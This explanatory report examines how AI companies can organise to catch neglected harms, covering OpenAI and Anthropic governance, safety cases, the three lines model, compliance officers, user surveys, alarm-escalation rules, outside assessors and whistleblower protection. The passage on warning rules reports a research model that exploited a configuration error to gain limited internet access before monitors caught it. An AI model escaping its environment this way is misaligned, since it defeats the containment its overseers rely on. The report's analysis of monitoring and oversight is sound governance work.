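A company may neglect a harm because nobody has the data, nobody's targets include it, nobody can stop a launch over it, or nobody dares to write it down. Each remedy deals with one or two of these causes. The evidence is strongest for giving safety staff money and authority that product managers don't control, for asking users about their experiences, and for giving employees a safe way to report problems. Safety cases, outside assessors and rules for passing on warnings are reasonable ideas, but AI companies have only just begun to try them.

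### Who recommends, who decides and who can reverse

A company can separate the power to judge a model's risks from the power to launch it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a deputy decides, and the board may reverse the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from the company's leaders. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, unless the information is highly sensitive. These rules make it harder for a chief executive to reject a warning unnoticed.

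Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, joined it in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15 percent over the next three years. These views give him reason to ask hard questions, but loss of control is already among the risks OpenAI lists. His appointment may do little to reveal harms that nobody reports to the committee.

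In *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, Сизов (2026) reports that the committee has the final say on releases, but the April 2025 framework gives the final decision to the chief executive. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general explains part of the difference, because it lets the committee require safeguards or halt a release even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. In practice, the chief executive seems to decide unless the committee steps in.

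Anthropic divides these powers differently.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leaders appoint | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Deciding on a release | The chief executive or a deputy, who can reject the group's advice | The officer has to approve relevant decisions |
| Stepping in from above | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | The board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally choose and remove most directors |

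On paper, Anthropic's officer has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because Anthropic needs the officer's approval, not just advice. But OpenAI's committee can act on a single model, while Anthropic's trust works mainly by choosing directors, which is a slow way to stop an imminent launch. Both the officer and the advisory group deal mainly with catastrophic risks, which leaves out updates like the flattering version of GPT-4o.

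The bank evidence gives some support to letting a risk officer go directly to the board, at least for risks that threaten profits.

### Release reviews and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a training run, a developer might claim that the model can't reach the internet, list every route out of the test environment, and show that each one is closed. This approach requires the developer to prove that the run is safe. During Columbia's last flight, by contrast, NASA's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger.

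OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Under its September 2026 guidelines, several senior people would review each case, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that any of them could veto the training run.

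Several vetoes can catch more mistakes than one. If three reviewers each notice half of all dangerous runs, and do so independently, at least one of them will object to 87.5 percent of those runs. If each also wrongly objects to one safe run in ten, the company will block 27 percent of its safe runs. But the reviewers won't be independent if they all read the same test results, and if those tests leave out a harm, three vetoes are no more likely to catch it than one.

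By November, OpenAI required a safety review before employees could use a model outside the research environment, and another before public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because its safety work wasn't finished. But the safeguards OpenAI described at the time were mostly against models escaping, misbehaving or helping malicious users.

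Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the most serious dangers. An AI company could easily make the same assumption about a new model because its earlier models caused no disaster.

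### The three lines model

Many banks divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model. Business managers take risks and have to control them. Risk and compliance staff set limits, advise the managers and challenge them. Internal auditors examine both groups and report to the board.

Jonas Schuett, who researches AI governance, applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). He argues that it could help a company find gaps in its risk coverage, manage risks better and keep its board informed. Suppose a company lists 20 harms and writes down who manages, oversees and audits the work on each one. If emotional dependence is on the list with nobody's name beside it, the gap is easy to see, but the exercise won't reveal a harm that nobody listed.

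The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to follow, has a similar division.

| Role | Likely holder at an AI company | What the EU code asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Running the risk | Research and product leaders | Executives who manage the risk and may delegate daily work |
| Overseeing those who run it | Chief risk officer | An executive who isn't also responsible for research or product development |
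| Auditing both | Head of internal audit | Someone who checks whether the process is adequate, with outside help where appropriate |
| Supervising the whole system | Board of directors | A board committee or another suitable independent body |

OpenAI has merged safety and research, and Mia Glaese is vice president of both, so the rule about the overseeing executive seems to make her ineligible for that role. OpenAI makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for supervision under the code and mentions continuing legal and compliance reviews, but it doesn't name the executive who monitors risk. The company's chief compliance officer may do this. If so, the person with the required independence could be quite far from the researchers who know what the models can do.

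Banks' experience with the three lines is discouraging. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the model had given banks a false sense of security. It found that responsibilities had become blurred and that risk and compliance staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making money. The model sets out which jobs a company should create, but the people in those jobs still need rank, data and a budget.

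### Independent compliance officers

The EU's Digital Services Act has a stricter rule for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 41 requires a compliance function that is independent of the company's operations and has enough authority, resources and access to the top management body. The head of compliance reports directly to that body and can warn it about risks. Removing the head requires the body's approval, so a product manager can't do it alone in response to an unwelcome warning.

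These officers are also responsible for a wider range of risks than most frontier safety staff. They must make sure the company identifies and reports its systemic risks, which under this law include harm to children and to people's mental and physical well-being, even if no single incident kills 50 people. But the law applies to a chatbot only if it legally counts as a very large platform or search engine.

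The platforms' first risk assessments suggest that independence isn't enough. In 2025, a group of European civil society organisations analysed the published reports and found that they concentrated on what users post and contained little about risks from the platforms' design, such as feeds that encourage compulsive use. The compliance officers may have lacked data on design, or their companies may have left it out of the published versions. The departments and their reports may also be what Lauren Edelman called symbolic structures, which display attention to the law but don't necessarily change what a company does.

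Article 41 is evidence that a law can set a reporting line. Researchers have not yet shown that the new line changed what platforms measure. To do so, they would need to compare the platforms' internal metrics from before and after the rule.

### A second reporting line

Central safety teams can be too far from a product to notice a bad design early, and embedded specialists may depend on the person whose product they question. A company could try to avoid both problems by giving embedded specialists a second manager in the central team. The product manager would direct their daily work, while the head of safety would set their goals, pay and promotions.

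NASA tried something similar after the Columbia accident. It gave engineering and safety staff a separate chain of authority, funding that didn't come from the programmes they checked, and a formal way to escalate disagreements. The shuttle's 22 later flights without a fatal accident are weak evidence that these changes worked. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, there was about a two in three chance of 22 safe flights even without any improvement.

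*Balancing the Dual Responsibilities of Business Unit Controllers* (Victor Maas and Michal Matějka, 2009) reports a survey of 134 controllers, accountants who work inside a business unit but also have duties to head office. Where head office put more emphasis on those duties, controllers felt more conflict between their two roles, and those who felt more conflict reported more manipulation of their unit's figures. The survey can't establish cause, but it suggests that giving specialists a second superior may leave them with conflicting duties without making their measurements more honest.

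A central team is probably better for rare and severe harms, because it can compare risks across products and a few experts can do most of the testing. Embedded staff have an advantage with harms that come from a product's design, because they are present when someone proposes, for example, that a chatbot message lonely users at midnight. A second reporting line to the central team could plausibly protect embedded staff, provided that the central team controls their careers and the company decides in advance whose instructions prevail. This arrangement hasn't been tested well at an AI company.

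### Surveys and named owners

Arturo Béjar's survey of Instagram users' experiences measured unwanted sexual advances that Meta's counts of violations largely missed, which is direct evidence that such surveys can uncover a neglected harm. His findings reached senior executives, who he says did too little about them.

A chatbot company would have to ask slightly different questions, because people who depend on a chatbot may be happy with it. It could ask how well they sleep, how often they see friends and whether they have tried to cut down. If 50,000 randomly chosen users all answered every three months, and 1 percent reported losing sleep because of the chatbot, that would be 500 people, and the true rate among all users would probably be between 0.9 and 1.1 percent. If the company asked the same people before and after an update, it could notice a change that a two-week A/B test would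 miss. It would still need a comparison group to know whether the update caused the change.

Someone then has to act on the answers. OpenAI already had survey results on users' well-being when it launched the update that made ChatGPT flatter them, but the people preparing the launch didn't have to look at the results. If each harm had a named owner, that person would have had to bring the results to the launch meeting.

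Since 2016, British law has required banks to give particular responsibilities to named senior managers and to keep a map of who is responsible for what. When the Bank of England's regulatory arm reviewed the system in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed said they believed it had improved behaviour, though banks have an incentive to give their regulator a favourable answer. OpenAI's September guidelines apply a similar idea to training. IT之家 reports that the research leaders in charge of a training run would be accountable for its safety case and for any incident, and that this would count in their performance reviews.

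Such an owner may be tempted to make the number look good. A manager whose bonus is tied to lowering the rate of emotional dependence can reduce the reported rate by defining dependence more narrowly, as Meta's staff could partly do with hate speech. It would be safer to make one person responsible for reducing the harm and have someone in another department measure it. The company also needs an owner for harms that aren't on the list, because people will otherwise tend to miss them.

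### Rules for passing on warnings

After the failure to pass on warnings in 2026, OpenAI introduced a rule for likely breaches of critical security boundaries. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams together when it detects one. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The September guidelines also recommend that a run stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

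This is a good way to bypass the usual reporting lines. Three departments learn of the problem at once, so the warning doesn't depend on one manager's decision to pass it on, and staff must justify continuing rather than stopping. OpenAI also funded the rule, and estimates that monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Monitors had an early success in September, when they detected a research model that had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. The company was under intense public scrutiny at the time, so it is too soon to know whether staff will be as strict when there is less scrutiny. False alarms could also wear them down. If the system raises 20 false alarms a day and each takes three people half an hour, they will use 30 hours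 of staff time daily, and someone will eventually suggest making the monitor less sensitive.

The rule only helps with harms that a monitor can recognise within minutes. For slow harms, a company could use a version with a longer deadline. If a trust and safety reviewer notices that thousands of users are chatting for ten hours a day, the person responsible for emotional dependence might have two weeks to reply, after which the question would go to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI already sends that group disagreements over disclosing safety incidents, so the group has some practice settling disputes between staff.

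### Outside access

Outsiders can study harms that nobody inside has a reason to look for. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Two months later, the company began a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The pilot's protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

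Critics think assessors have far less access than promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx values such conversations because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

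The restriction on conversations could make neglected harms much harder to find. An assessor who arrives with a list of questions about sabotage may learn a lot about sabotage, but would probably have to talk informally with a researcher to find out that the researcher has worrying data about teenagers.

The pilot's topics also concern models more than users. Studying dependence would require data on how people use a chatbot over months. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks, could serve as a template. An AI company could give researchers conversation summaries from a privacy-preserving tool like Anthropic's Clio, along with survey answers from users who agree to take part. The main weakness is that researchers have to know what to ask for, and a company can't provide data on harms it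 never recorded.

### Protection for staff who report problems

Employees often notice a problem before a regulator or an assessor does. The best evidence on internal reporting comes from outside AI. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million reports that employees of American companies had made through internal hotlines. Companies whose staff used the hotlines more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. Better-run companies may simply encourage more reports, but the result contradicts some managers' view that few reports are a good sign.

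OpenAI's policies allow any employee to raise a concern about how the company follows its Preparedness Framework. In early October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on the investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, and Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports the company's side. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes an internal memo and a public statement that followed the researchers' letter.

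In that letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they dealt with outside organisations within the norms of the time. They told OpenAI's oversight bodies that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outsiders. Outsiders can't settle who is right about the firings. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, colleagues who don't know what contact with outsiders is allowed have a reason to avoid even permitted contact.

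The researchers also feared that OpenAI would stop working with METR or give auditors much less access. METR is one of the four assessors in the November pilot, so the first fear hasn't come true. The list of approved contacts gives staff a clearer rule, but it also means fewer conversations.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act forbids developers to punish employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a violation of the act, or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and keep the person who made the report informed of the company's response. This should help an employee who believes a model could escape its test environment. An employee who believes a chatbot is making thousands of teenagers lonelier would have to look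 for protection in other laws, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover loneliness.
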